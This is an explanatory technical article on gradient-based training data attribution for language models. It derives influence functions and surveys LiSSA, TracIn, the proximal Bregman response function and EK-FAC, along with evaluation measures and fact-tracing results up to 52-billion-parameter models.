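# Gradient-based training data attribution for large language models at pretraining scale

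## What influence scores estimate and how they are judged

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. For a large language model, the behaviour is usually one completion of one prompt, and this prompt-completion pair is called the query. An attribution method scores every passage in the training corpus for the query, and the highest-scoring passages are called its proponents. If developers could trust this ranking, they could trace a wrong answer to the training text that contributed to it, or choose training data for a particular purpose.

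Most methods that scale to modern language models derive from the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to measure how much a fitted model depends on any single observation. Koh and Liang (2017) brought it to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They began by asking how a model's predictions would change if it had been trained without one of its training examples.

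### The leave-one-out question

A direct way to measure a training example's influence on a query is to delete the example, retrain the model, and compare the two models on the query. The difference is the example's leave-one-out effect, and measuring it for every example requires a separate training run for each. The influence function estimates this difference from the original model alone, using the loss, its gradient and its Hessian.

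The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text, so a confident and correct prediction has a loss near zero. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the average loss over the corpus. The gradient of the loss on one example lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The Hessian is a square table of the training loss's second derivatives, with a row and a column for every parameter. It describes the curvature of the training loss, which climbs steeply in some directions and hardly changes in others as the parameters move away from their trained values.

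### Deriving the score

Write L(z, θ) for the loss on example z when the parameters are θ, and θ₀ for the parameters that minimise the average loss over n training examples. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At ε = 0 this is the original model. At ε = −1/n the extra term cancels z's own share of the average, which amounts to deleting z. At any minimum the gradient of the whole objective is zero:

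(1/n) Σᵢ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

This has to remain true as ε moves away from zero. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ₀) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

where H is the Hessian of the average training loss. The extra weight pushes the parameters down the slope of z's own loss. The inverse Hessian sets how far they go in each direction: a long way where the other training examples are nearly indifferent, and hardly at all where a move would cost them a lot. The chain rule then carries the shift over to the loss on a query q:

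dL(q)/dε = −∇L(q, θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

This is the influence function, which combines the query gradient, the inverse Hessian and the training gradient. Multiplying it by −1/n estimates how much the query's loss would change if z were deleted.

A model with a single parameter, θ, illustrates the formula. Let the training data be the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, and let the loss be half the squared distance between θ and a data point. The best θ is the mean, 3, and the Hessian is 1. The example 6 has gradient 3 − 6 = −3, so extra weight on it moves θ upwards at rate 3, and deleting it should move θ by −3/4, to 2.25. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is actually 2, so the estimated change is a quarter smaller than the real one, though with a thousand examples it would be only 0.1% smaller.

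With one parameter, the Hessian only rescales influence scores, but with many parameters it can change which training examples appear helpful or harmful. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed influence with and without the H⁻¹ term. Without it, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, and every 1 appeared to hurt. With it, many of the 7s were scored as harmful, because the model treated them as very different from the test image.

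Papers differ on the sign of the influence score. In Koh and Liang's convention, a helpful example has a negative score because giving it more weight lowers the query's loss. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) flips the sign, so a positive score marks an example whose removal would lower the model's confidence. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) also drops the minus sign. The flipped convention is easier to work with because proponents are the examples with the largest scores.

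### Three assumptions, two of them false for language models

The derivation assumes that the trained parameters are at a minimum of the training loss, because its first step requires a zero gradient. It also assumes that the Hessian H is positive definite, meaning the loss curves upwards in every direction, so that the minimum is unique and H has an inverse. Finally, the change in the training example's weight must be small, because the formula extrapolates linearly from ε = 0 to ε = −1/n.

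Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets these conditions well enough. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a general corpus, violates the first two. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that developers stop before convergence to save money and avoid overfitting. Large networks also tend to have many equally good minima, joined by directions in which the loss is flat, and a flat direction leaves H without an inverse. Negative curvature, which can easily occur away from a minimum, is in one way worse, because the formula still returns a number but the estimated shift points the wrong way.

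The usual fix is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton approximation, whose curvature is never negative, and add a small constant to the diagonal, a step known as damping. This makes the matrix invertible. But Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argue in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the modified formula estimates something more local than the effect of retraining from scratch.

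The assumption that the change is small holds up best, at least when the change is removing a single passage from hundreds of millions. It is much less safe for large groups, and Koh and Liang left open how to estimate, for example, the effect of a whole subpopulation of patients in medical data. Leave-one-out can also miss the effect of a group. If two hundred passages state the same fact, deleting any one of them may change almost nothing, even though the model learned the fact from them collectively. Sindlinger and colleagues list this among the doubts about leave-one-out as a target, along with its sensitivity to randomness in training. Two runs on identical data already differ, perhaps by more than one passage could account for.

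### Why size is the obstacle

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of English web text. They counted 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens (word fragments) in the corpus. Answering the leave-one-out question by retraining without each passage in turn would take 365 million more pretraining runs.

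The formula avoids retraining, but computing it exactly would take an impractical amount of storage and time. A gradient has one entry for each of the model's 8 billion parameters, so at four bytes per entry, the gradient for a single passage takes up 32 gigabytes. The gradients for all 365 million passages take up about 11.7 exabytes, or 11.7 million terabytes. The Hessian has 8 billion rows and 8 billion columns, which makes 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Storing them takes 256 exabytes, or half that if each symmetric pair is stored once. According to Koh and Liang, forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for n examples and p parameters. Here the p³ term alone is about 5 × 10²⁹, which would take about 16,000 years on a machine doing a billion billion operations a second.

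The formula requires only the product of H⁻¹ and a vector, so the inverse itself never has to be computed. Because the multiplications can be done in any order, one can compute H⁻¹∇L(q) once for a query and then take its dot product with each training gradient. This leaves one difficult curvature calculation per query, which can be approximated with little compute. The training gradients are still a problem. Recomputing them requires a pass over the entire corpus for each new batch of queries, and storing them takes exabytes unless they can be compressed.

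### Stating a fact and changing the model

Even if all of these problems were solved and the ranking were exact, the top passages for a factual query would not necessarily state the fact. An influential passage is one that changed what this particular model does, whatever the passage is about. Passages that state or logically imply the queried fact are called entailing, and a reader can identify them without access to the model. Chang and colleagues use "attribution" only for the search for entailing passages, which is narrower than its sense in the name of the field.

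The two properties were already hard to separate in the first benchmark for the problem. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) defined fact tracing as finding the training examples that taught a model a factual assertion, but their correct answers were sentences that express the fact. They noted that a model can learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that gives his birthplace as Honolulu, and that their labels mostly miss such indirect support.

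Chang and colleagues found looser connections between queries and their top passages. For a query about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which supports "Dutch" without implying it. The model correctly named Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, but the top passage for that query described a different man, a professor in California also named Alemayehu. A plausible reading is that the model guessed the answer from the name.

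Conversely, a passage may state the fact perfectly and have almost no influence because the model already predicts the fact well. The loss is then close to zero, so the gradient is tiny and training on the passage barely changes the model. Akyürek and colleagues call this saturation.

Some evidence on how common indirect support is comes from Sindlinger and colleagues, who trained a small model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and examined the ten sentences that one influence method ranked highest for each factual query. Only 19% mentioned both entities in the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. A poor estimator that favored sentences with matching names would also produce these percentages. However, the researchers also trained the model again after removing the sentences that mentioned both entities of a tested fact, along with separate mentions of the rarer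 entities. Accuracy on facts that the corpus supported fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filter matched names and aliases and will have missed some statements of the facts, which may explain part of the remaining accuracy. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models learn each fact mainly from the sentences that state it.

### Two measures of entailment

The appropriate measure depends on which property the researcher cares about. Mean reciprocal rank and recall at 10 come from search engine research and count entailing passages.

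Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, over queries, of one divided by the position of the first entailing passage in the ranking. If that passage is at position 1 for one query, 4 for another and 20 for a third, the MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.05)/3 = 0.43. A perfect method scores 1. MRR depends heavily on how many wrong passages are in the pool. When Chang and colleagues reran TRAK, an earlier gradient method, with about 300 distractors per query, its MRR was 0.401. When TRAK searched 19.6 million sentences, its MRR was 0.001.

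Chang and colleagues define recall at 10 as the share of queries with at least one entailing passage in the top ten. In the example just given, two of the three queries qualify, so it is 0.67. Akyürek and colleagues seem to use the same term for the share of all correct passages that appear in the top ten. In their synthetic test, 99.5% of the examples in a gradient method's top ten were correct, but its recall at 10 was only 8% because each query had dozens of correct examples. The recall at 10 figures from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

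### Two measures of influence

Measuring influence requires changing the model, and the tail-patch score does this with little compute. Chang and colleagues take the finished model, train it for one more step on a single retrieved passage using the pretraining settings, and record the change in the probability of the target text. They do this separately for each of the top ten passages and average the changes over passages and queries. For example, suppose the model gives the target a probability of 0.200, and separate steps on three retrieved passages change it to 0.212, 0.206 and 0.197. The score is the mean of +0.012, +0.006 and −0.003, which is +0.005, or half a percentage point. Because the score tests the effect of adding a passage at the very end of training, it is rather weak evidence about the passage's effect when the model first trained on it.

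The results show that the sentences that state a fact can differ from those that most change the model's predictions. On about 5,400 factual queries, the sentences that the dataset marks as entailing had a tail-patch score of +0.52%. The top sentences from BM25, a search method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and doesn't use the model, scored +0.41%. Those from TrackStar, the gradient method that Chang and colleagues built, scored +0.90%. On MRR, however, BM25 scored higher than TrackStar (0.592 against 0.365), so which method looks better depends on the measure reported.

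The more demanding test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *TRAK* (Park et al., 2023) introduced for attribution methods. The evaluator draws many random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time, and trains a new model on each. The attribution method predicts each model's output on a query by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over queries.

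For a small case, take four training examples A, B, C and D with scores 3, 1, 0 and −1, and four retrained models.

| Examples kept | Sum of scores | Probability of target after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | 0.30 |
| A, C | 3 | 0.34 |
| B, D | 0 | 0.12 |
| C, D | −1 | 0.10 |

The prediction has the top two models in the wrong order and the rest right, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.8. Multiplying all four scores by a thousand would not change the correlation. As *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes, a rank correlation does not test whether the predicted changes have the correct size.

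Dropping half the data is also a much larger change than the infinitesimal one assumed in the derivation. The LDS therefore tests influence scores on whether effects add up across large groups, which the derivation does not guarantee. The exact fraction may not matter much, since Park and colleagues found that LDS values measured on subsets of 50% and 75% of the data were highly correlated.

The main difficulty is that evaluation requires training many models. The benchmarks in *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, use 50 models per task. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used 100 subsets and trained several models on each with different random seeds. The repeated runs reduce the effect of training noise, which pulls the score towards zero. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*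 (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that, with R runs per subset, the measured Pearson correlation is the true one divided by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the variance due to training noise relative to the variance due to the choice of data. The paper estimates λ at 3.43 for an image classifier, so a method with a true correlation of 0.5 would score 0.24 with one run per subset and 0.39 with five. For a small language model, λ was 0.39, and a method with the same true correlation would score 0.42 with one run. Published scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore hard to compare, and a low score may be partly due to training noise rather than the attribution method.

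Vary and colleagues estimate the noise and correct for it, which let them reproduce the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings. This reduction helps with a small network, but the 8-billion-parameter model would still need eight separate pretraining runs on half the corpus, even with only four subsets and two runs each. Chang and colleagues judged retraining tests intractable at that scale and used the tail-patch score instead.

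## The first gradient methods and the early evidence against them

Statisticians first applied influence functions to linear models and very small datasets. Koh and Liang mention one experiment from 1980 with 24 data points and 10 parameters, a size at which inverting the Hessian is trivial. Koh and Liang used iterative solvers from optimisation research to apply influence functions to neural networks.

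### Inverting the Hessian without building it

The solvers depend on a shortcut for multiplying the Hessian H by a vector v. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in direction v. Software can compute it for one training example in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, without storing the full Hessian.

Koh and Liang used two methods to get from such products to H⁻¹v, where v is the query gradient. Conjugate gradients, the older method, searches for the vector t that minimises ½tᵀHt − vᵀt, which is exactly H⁻¹v. Each step of the search requires a pass over all the training data. LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm) is faster because it builds up the answer from small random samples:

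u₀ = v, and then uⱼ = v + (I − H)uⱼ₋₁

If the estimates converge to u, then u = v + (I − H)u, so Hu = v and u = H⁻¹v. At each step, LiSSA replaces H with the Hessian of one randomly drawn example or a small batch.

For a single direction with curvature 0.5 and v = 1, the correct answer is 2, and the successive estimates are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. With a curvature of 0.01, the correct answer is 100, but the estimate reaches only about 64 after 100 steps. Stopping early therefore understates movement in flat directions, much as damping does. With negative curvature, the estimates grow without limit, so LiSSA needs damping on most neural networks.

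Koh and Liang first tested the scores on logistic regression, using 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They deleted each of the 500 highest-scoring images in turn, retraining each time, and the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. They then tested a neural network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged after 500,000 training steps. For the 100 most influential images, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. Here they retrained from the already trained parameters, not from scratch, which probably improved the agreement.

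LiSSA has to repeat its computation for every query. Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, approximated the Hessian once and reused the result. They used Arnoldi iteration, which repeatedly multiplies an arbitrary starting vector by the Hessian. Each multiplication stretches the vector most along the directions of greatest curvature, so a modest number of multiplications can find them. According to *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), Schioppa and colleagues computed 200 such vectors and kept about 50 directions. The method applies the inverse Hessian within those directions by projecting a gradient onto them and dividing each component by the curvature there.

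On one network the Arnoldi computation took 353 seconds, and LiSSA was about 10,000 times slower. But Arnoldi iteration keeps the directions with the most curvature, while the exact formula divides by curvature and so gives the most weight to the flattest directions, which Arnoldi discards. Memory is also a problem, since 200 vectors the size of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 6.4 terabytes. On the network used for the timing comparison, a method that compares compressed gradients and ignores curvature found mislabelled training examples slightly more reliably. More accurate Hessian products did not change this, and Schioppa and colleagues suggested that plain gradient similarity might suit that network and task better.

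### TracIn: following the loss through training

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues had already dropped the Hessian in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020). Their method, TracIn, attributes what happened in the actual training run to individual training examples, whereas the influence function estimates what would happen in a different run.

Suppose each training step uses one example, and we measure the query's loss before and after every step. The idealised influence of example z is the total fall in the query's loss over the steps that used z. The influences of all training examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss over training.

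This bookkeeping requires knowing the query before training begins, so Pruthi and colleagues approximate it. A step of plain gradient descent on z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z, θ), where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the query's loss falls by roughly

η ∇L(q, θ) · ∇L(z, θ)

The two gradients point in similar directions when a step that helps the model predict z also helps it predict q. In a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, the estimate based on their dot product had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in loss at each step. When a step uses a batch of b examples, TracIn gives each example 1/b of its dot product.

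The last approximation replaces the full history of training with a few checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters that developers save along the way:

TracIn(z, q) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(z, θₖ) · ∇L(q, θₖ)

Here θₖ is the k-th checkpoint and ηₖ is the learning rate at that stage. The formula assumes the model saw each example once between checkpoints, at a constant learning rate. If the dot products at three checkpoints are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and the learning rates are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01, the score is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.071. TracIn therefore estimates that training on z lowered the query's loss by about 0.071.

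TracIn does not require the model to have reached a minimum. It also handles duplicates better than leave-one-out does, because each copy of a passage gets credit for the steps that used it.

To test TracIn, Pruthi and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the images in a training set and ranked each image by its influence on its own loss. A mislabelled image should rank high because little else in the data helps the model predict its label. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, while the first 20% of the rankings from influence functions and a third method contained fewer than half. However, all three methods used only the network's last layer, and finding outliers is a weaker test than predicting which examples affect the model's output for a particular query.

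The derivation also assumes single-example batches and plain gradient descent, which the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes as unrealistic for large models. TracIn counts only the immediate effect of each training step, although later training can strengthen or erase it. Because the score is a raw dot product, examples with large gradients can dominate the rankings. In a text classification task, Pruthi and colleagues had to filter out misclassified training examples because they ranked among the strongest influences on many queries.

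### Poor agreement with retraining

Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 came from one very small network. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested whether such agreement holds in other networks. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, because the network it requires is small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They trained the network to convergence, removed training points one at a time, and retrained from the existing parameters for 7,500 steps.

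The Spearman correlation between influence scores and retraining results was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also reduced it considerably. Switching from the exact Hessian to a LiSSA estimate made only a marginal difference on Iris, so a better solver would not have fixed the problem.

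These correlations cover one query and the most influential sixth of the training points (at most 25 flowers), so the exact values are rather uncertain. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Basu and colleagues found that even the retraining results could be noisy and inaccurate, so a low correlation there may be due as much to errors in those results as to errors in the influence scores. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) later re-examined the metrics and procedures behind such comparisons.

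### Where the disagreement comes from

Bae and colleagues accepted that influence scores often fail to predict retraining, but disputed that this made the scores wrong. They built a series of intermediate procedures between retraining from scratch and computing the score, each differing from the previous one in a single way. For each network, they deleted one random training example in each of 20 runs and measured the distance between the network's outputs under each procedure and the next. The table gives the average distances for ResNet-20, an image classifier, and for a two-layer Transformer language model. The two networks produce outputs on different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

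| Change to the procedure | ResNet-20 on digits | Transformer on text |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from the trained parameters instead of from scratch | 4.43 | 57.9 |
| Add a penalty for moving away from those parameters (damping) | 4.06 | 30.8 |
| Hold the model to its current predictions instead of training it further on the labels | 4.94 | 61.7 |
| Replace the optimisation with a linear approximation | 0.001 | 5.0 |
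| Solve the resulting equations with LiSSA | 0.002 | 3.3 |

The linear approximation and LiSSA introduce calculation errors. The other changes alter what the score is meant to estimate, and they account for nearly all of the distance, about 150 of 159 for the Transformer.

The earlier one-parameter example, with data points 1, 2, 3 and 6, shows the effect of further training most clearly. Suppose training stopped early, at θ = 2.5, short of the mean of 3. Retraining to convergence without the 6 gives θ = 2, a change of −0.5. But more training on all four points would have raised θ by 0.5, so removing the 6 accounts for a change of −1. The influence formula, evaluated at 2.5, gives −3.5/4, or −0.875, which is a poor estimate of −0.5 but a fairly accurate estimate of −1.

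Bae and colleagues ran the equivalent check on small networks by continuing training twice, once with the example and once without it, and taking the difference between the two runs. On four datasets, this difference had a Pearson correlation of 0.52 to 0.92 with influence scores, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 when they continued training only without the example.

### The proximal Bregman response function

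Bae and colleagues then defined the quantity that influence scores do approximate, and named it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes how the parameters would move if one changed the weight on a single example while keeping the model's other predictions, and the parameters themselves, close to where they are. Write θₛ for the parameters at the end of training, converged or not, and f(xᵢ, θ) for the model's output on training input xᵢ. With the same extra weight ε as before, the PBRF is:

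θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θₛ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

Setting ε = −1/n again represents deleting z. The last term is damping, with strength λ. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a new output y has moved from the current output yₛ:

Dᵢ(y, yₛ) = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(yₛ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yₛ)ᵀ(y − yₛ)

where ℓᵢ(y) is the loss on example i when the model outputs y. Subtracting the slope removes any incentive to keep reducing the training loss. With squared error, ½(y − t)², the target t cancels and leaves ½(y − yₛ)². With the usual language-model loss, minimising the divergence amounts to training the model on its own current predictions instead of the actual next words.

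Because the divergence is never negative and equals zero at the current outputs, θₛ minimises the new objective when ε = 0, even if training stopped early. The gradient at θₛ is therefore zero, as the original derivation required. Linearising the PBRF around θₛ gives the influence formula with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix G + λI in place of H.

Influence scores match the PBRF much more closely than they match retraining. On ResNet-20, their Pearson correlation was 0.09 with retraining from scratch, 0.02 with retraining from the trained parameters, and 0.81 with the PBRF. On four other image classifiers, the correlation with the PBRF was between 0.93 and 0.99. Koh and Liang found a much higher correlation with retraining, 0.86, but they tested the 100 images with the highest scores, while Bae and colleagues deleted images at random. Most random deletions probably have effects too small to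 distinguish from the other changes that retraining causes.

These results show that the approximation is good, at least for small image classifiers. Whether the PBRF is the right target depends on the use. It seems adequate for finding mislabelled data. Bae and colleagues caught over 80% of the wrong labels in a set of digits by checking the 20% of images with the highest PBRF scores. A developer who wants to know which passages a language model learned a fact from has a different problem, because the PBRF starts from the finished model, after the learning has happened. Damping further complicates the choice of target, because increasing it reduces calculation errors but moves the target further from retraining.

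The PBRF nevertheless became the standard justification for using influence functions on networks that have not converged. Grosse and colleagues adopted it along with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) still relies on it.

### Tracing facts in a fine-tuned language model

Akyürek and colleagues tested whether gradient methods could find the training examples from which a language model had learned a fact, which none of these earlier experiments had done. They fine-tuned mT5-base, a multilingual model that fills in missing words, on about 1.5 million masked examples from Wikipedia abstracts whose existing annotations mark the facts each sentence expresses. For their main comparison, they kept only queries that the model answered incorrectly before fine-tuning and correctly afterwards.

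Influence functions needed too much computation for this test even with Koh and Liang's approximations, so Akyürek and colleagues used TracIn to represent the gradient methods. TracIn was also too slow to run on every example, so for each query they scored only a candidate set of all the correct sentences, the top 100 results from BM25, 100 examples with the same answer and 100 random ones. This favoured TracIn, because it faced fewer wrong sentences than in a full search, while BM25's ranking was the same as in a full search. They also tuned TracIn's layers and checkpoints and rescaled its gradients with the optimizer's second-moment estimates, but did not tune BM25.

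BM25 still had the highest mean reciprocal rank, at 0.776. TracIn scored 0.486 with checkpoints from fine-tuning and 0.624 with checkpoints from pretraining. The best combination of TracIn with a comparison of the model's internal representations scored 0.677. BM25 also had the highest mean reciprocal rank in later tests at pretraining scale.

TracIn is supposed to trace the steps by which a model learned something, so it is odd that it did better with pretraining checkpoints. Those checkpoints were saved before the model saw the fine-tuning examples, so the scores can only reflect how similar the gradients were, not what the examples did to the model. The benchmark also suits word-matching methods, because its correct answers are sentences that state the fact in question.

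Akyürek and colleagues ran a second test with facts about 5,000 invented entities. Each entity had several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", so a query and the sentences that answered it often had fewer words in common. TracIn had a perfect mean reciprocal rank of 1.00, against 0.877 for BM25. This test removed two of TracIn's disadvantages, because the facts could not have been in the model's pretraining data and word matching helped BM25 less. It is unclear how much each disadvantage contributed to BM25's lead on real facts.

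## Kronecker-factored curvature in models of up to 52 billion parameters

Akyürek and colleagues left influence functions out of their fact-tracing test because solving for the inverse Hessian took too long. Grosse and colleagues avoided most of this computation by fitting a compact approximation of the curvature once and reusing it for every query. Their approximation, EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), keeps every direction within a layer, including the flat ones that Arnoldi iteration discards. They used it to compute influence scores for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest previous application had been to image models with 300 million parameters.

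### The curvature of one linear layer

A linear layer multiplies a vector a of M inputs by a matrix of weights W to produce P outputs. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs. For one token, the gradient with respect to the weights is

∇W = g aᵀ

so the entry for the weight from input m to output p is simply gₚaₘ. The layer has M × P weights, but M + P numbers determine the whole gradient.

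The curvature can use the same structure. For a language model, the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the average product of the gradient with itself, as long as one draws the target tokens from the model's own predictions. (Using the real next tokens gives a different matrix with less favourable properties.) Take one weight from input m to output p, and another from input m′ to output p′. Their entry in the matrix is the average, over tokens, of

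(aₘ aₘ′) × (gₚ gₚ′)

K-FAC, the older method that EK-FAC improves on, assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of its output gradients. The average of the product then equals the product of two separate averages, and the layer's entire curvature matrix follows from two much smaller ones:

G ≈ A ⊗ S, where A is the average of a aᵀ and S is the average of g gᵀ

Here ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of A by the whole of S. K-FAC also ignores curvature between weights in different layers, so each layer has its own block and one can invert the blocks separately.

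Inverting a block requires only the inverses of A and S. If V is the query gradient for this layer, arranged as a P × M matrix like the weights, then multiplying it by the inverse curvature gives S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67.1 million weights. The table compares the layer's full curvature block with what EK-FAC stores.

| Stored item | Dimensions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
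| Eigenvectors of A | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Eigenvectors of S | 16,384 × 16,384 | 268.4 million |
| Corrected eigenvalues | 16,384 × 4,096 | 67.1 million |
| EK-FAC total | | 352.3 million |
| Full curvature block | 67.1 million × 67.1 million | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |

At four bytes per number, the full block takes up 18 petabytes and the EK-FAC version 1.4 gigabytes, a reduction by a factor of nearly 13 million. The number of operations needed for inversion falls by an even larger factor, from about 3 × 10²³ to 4.5 × 10¹². EK-FAC still takes 5.25 times as much storage as the layer's weights, mostly for the eigenvectors on the wider side. For a layer with equal numbers of inputs and outputs, EK-FAC takes three times as much storage as the weights.

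### Correcting and damping the eigenvalues

The independence assumption is usually wrong to some degree. Suppose a layer has one input and one output, and processes two equally common tokens. The first has a = 2 and g = 1, and the second has a = 1 and g = 2. The averages of a² and g² are both 2.5, so K-FAC estimates the curvature as 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, but the actual average of (ga)² is 4.

EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each one directly. The directions come from the eigenvectors of A and S, which form the columns of the matrices Q and R respectively. In these coordinates, a gradient V becomes RᵀVQ. EK-FAC computes this for a sample of gradients and averages the square of each entry, which gives one corrected eigenvalue Λₚₘ for each of the M × P directions. In the one-weight example, it would recover the correct value of 4.

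Applying the inverse curvature to a query gradient then takes three steps:

1. Rotate the gradient into the new coordinates: V′ = RᵀVQ.
2. Divide each entry V′ₚₘ by Λₚₘ + λ, where λ is the damping.
3. Rotate the result back: RV′Qᵀ.

The correction is also useful because a passage contains many tokens, and its gradient is the sum of theirs. For a passage of T tokens, the curvature grows in proportion to T if the token gradients are unrelated, and to T² if they are identical. Grosse and colleagues expected the growth to vary by direction, closer to T for grammar and closer to T² for the topic of a passage. They therefore fitted A and S as if tokens were independent, but measured the eigenvalues with gradients summed over whole sequences. The curvature along each chosen direction is then right on average, although the directions may not be the best ones.

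"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" sets the damping λ in each layer to 0.1 times the mean eigenvalue. If the mean is 1, λ is 0.1. The divisor for a direction with curvature 10 then rises only to 10.1, but for a direction with curvature 0.001 it rises to 0.101, which shrinks the estimated movement about a hundredfold. A few very large eigenvalues can pull up the mean, so this rule probably dampens many directions strongly. Extreme damping makes every divisor in a layer nearly the same, and the layer's contribution to the score becomes approximately a rescaled dot product of gradients.

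### Searching the training data of a 52-billion-parameter model

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They included only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a Transformer's parameters. They treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed.

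"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" tested the EK-FAC approximation by comparing its scores with the proximal Bregman response function, the quantity that influence functions approximate in unconverged networks. The comparison covered several small networks and the 810-million-parameter language model, with 500 random training examples for each query. EK-FAC's scores correlated with this target about as well as LiSSA's, and both did better than a plain dot product of gradients. With several queries, EK-FAC was also orders of magnitude faster, because LiSSA has to start again for each one. The comparison did not include models larger than 810 million parameters, however, and the largest models needed a further approximation that split each layer's matrices into smaller blocks to save memory.

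Once the curvature problem was dealt with, the training gradients required the most computation. One way to reduce this was to keep only the 10,000 sequences that best matched the query under TF-IDF, a word-matching method closely related to BM25. This made the search manageable but biased it against the most interesting cases, in which a training sequence influences the model without sharing many words with the query.

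The alternative was to scan unfiltered data and use each training gradient for many queries before discarding it. This requires holding all the query gradients in memory, and each is normally as large as the part of the model under study. But a layer's gradient for a query of T tokens is a sum of T products of the form g aᵀ, so it can be stored much more compactly. Grosse and colleagues found that 32 such products were enough to represent a layer's query gradient after the curvature correction, with negligible error in the scores. For the layer in the table, this reduces 67.1 million numbers to about 655,000, which let them hold hundreds of query gradients in memory.

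Most of the experiments scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens. This was a fraction of the pretraining corpus, so the scans probably missed sequences with more influence than any they found. The distribution of scores had suggested that 5 million random sequences would usually contain ten as influential as the top ten from the TF-IDF search.

### Influence across model sizes

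Influence scores for the 52-billion-parameter model suggest that none of the behaviours studied came from a single training sequence. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of a sequence would multiply the probability of the whole completion by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none reached 1 in the eight queries whose distributions Grosse and colleagues plotted. Influence was still very uneven. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The top ten sequences can therefore be a useful sample of the influential training data even if they account for little of the model's output.

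The most influential sequences changed considerably with model size. One query was a school arithmetic problem about a girl selling clips to her friends. For the smallest model, Grosse and colleagues show a sequence from a legal dispute about clips on an elevator cable. For the largest, the top sequence solved a trigonometry problem and the next worked through an average number of friends. Another query asked the models to complete a search algorithm with uninformative variable names. The smallest model's top sequence repeated the letters A, B and C, while a Java version of the same algorithm ranked near the top for the largest model. Simple factual queries were an exception, as even the smallest model's top sequences often contained the answer.

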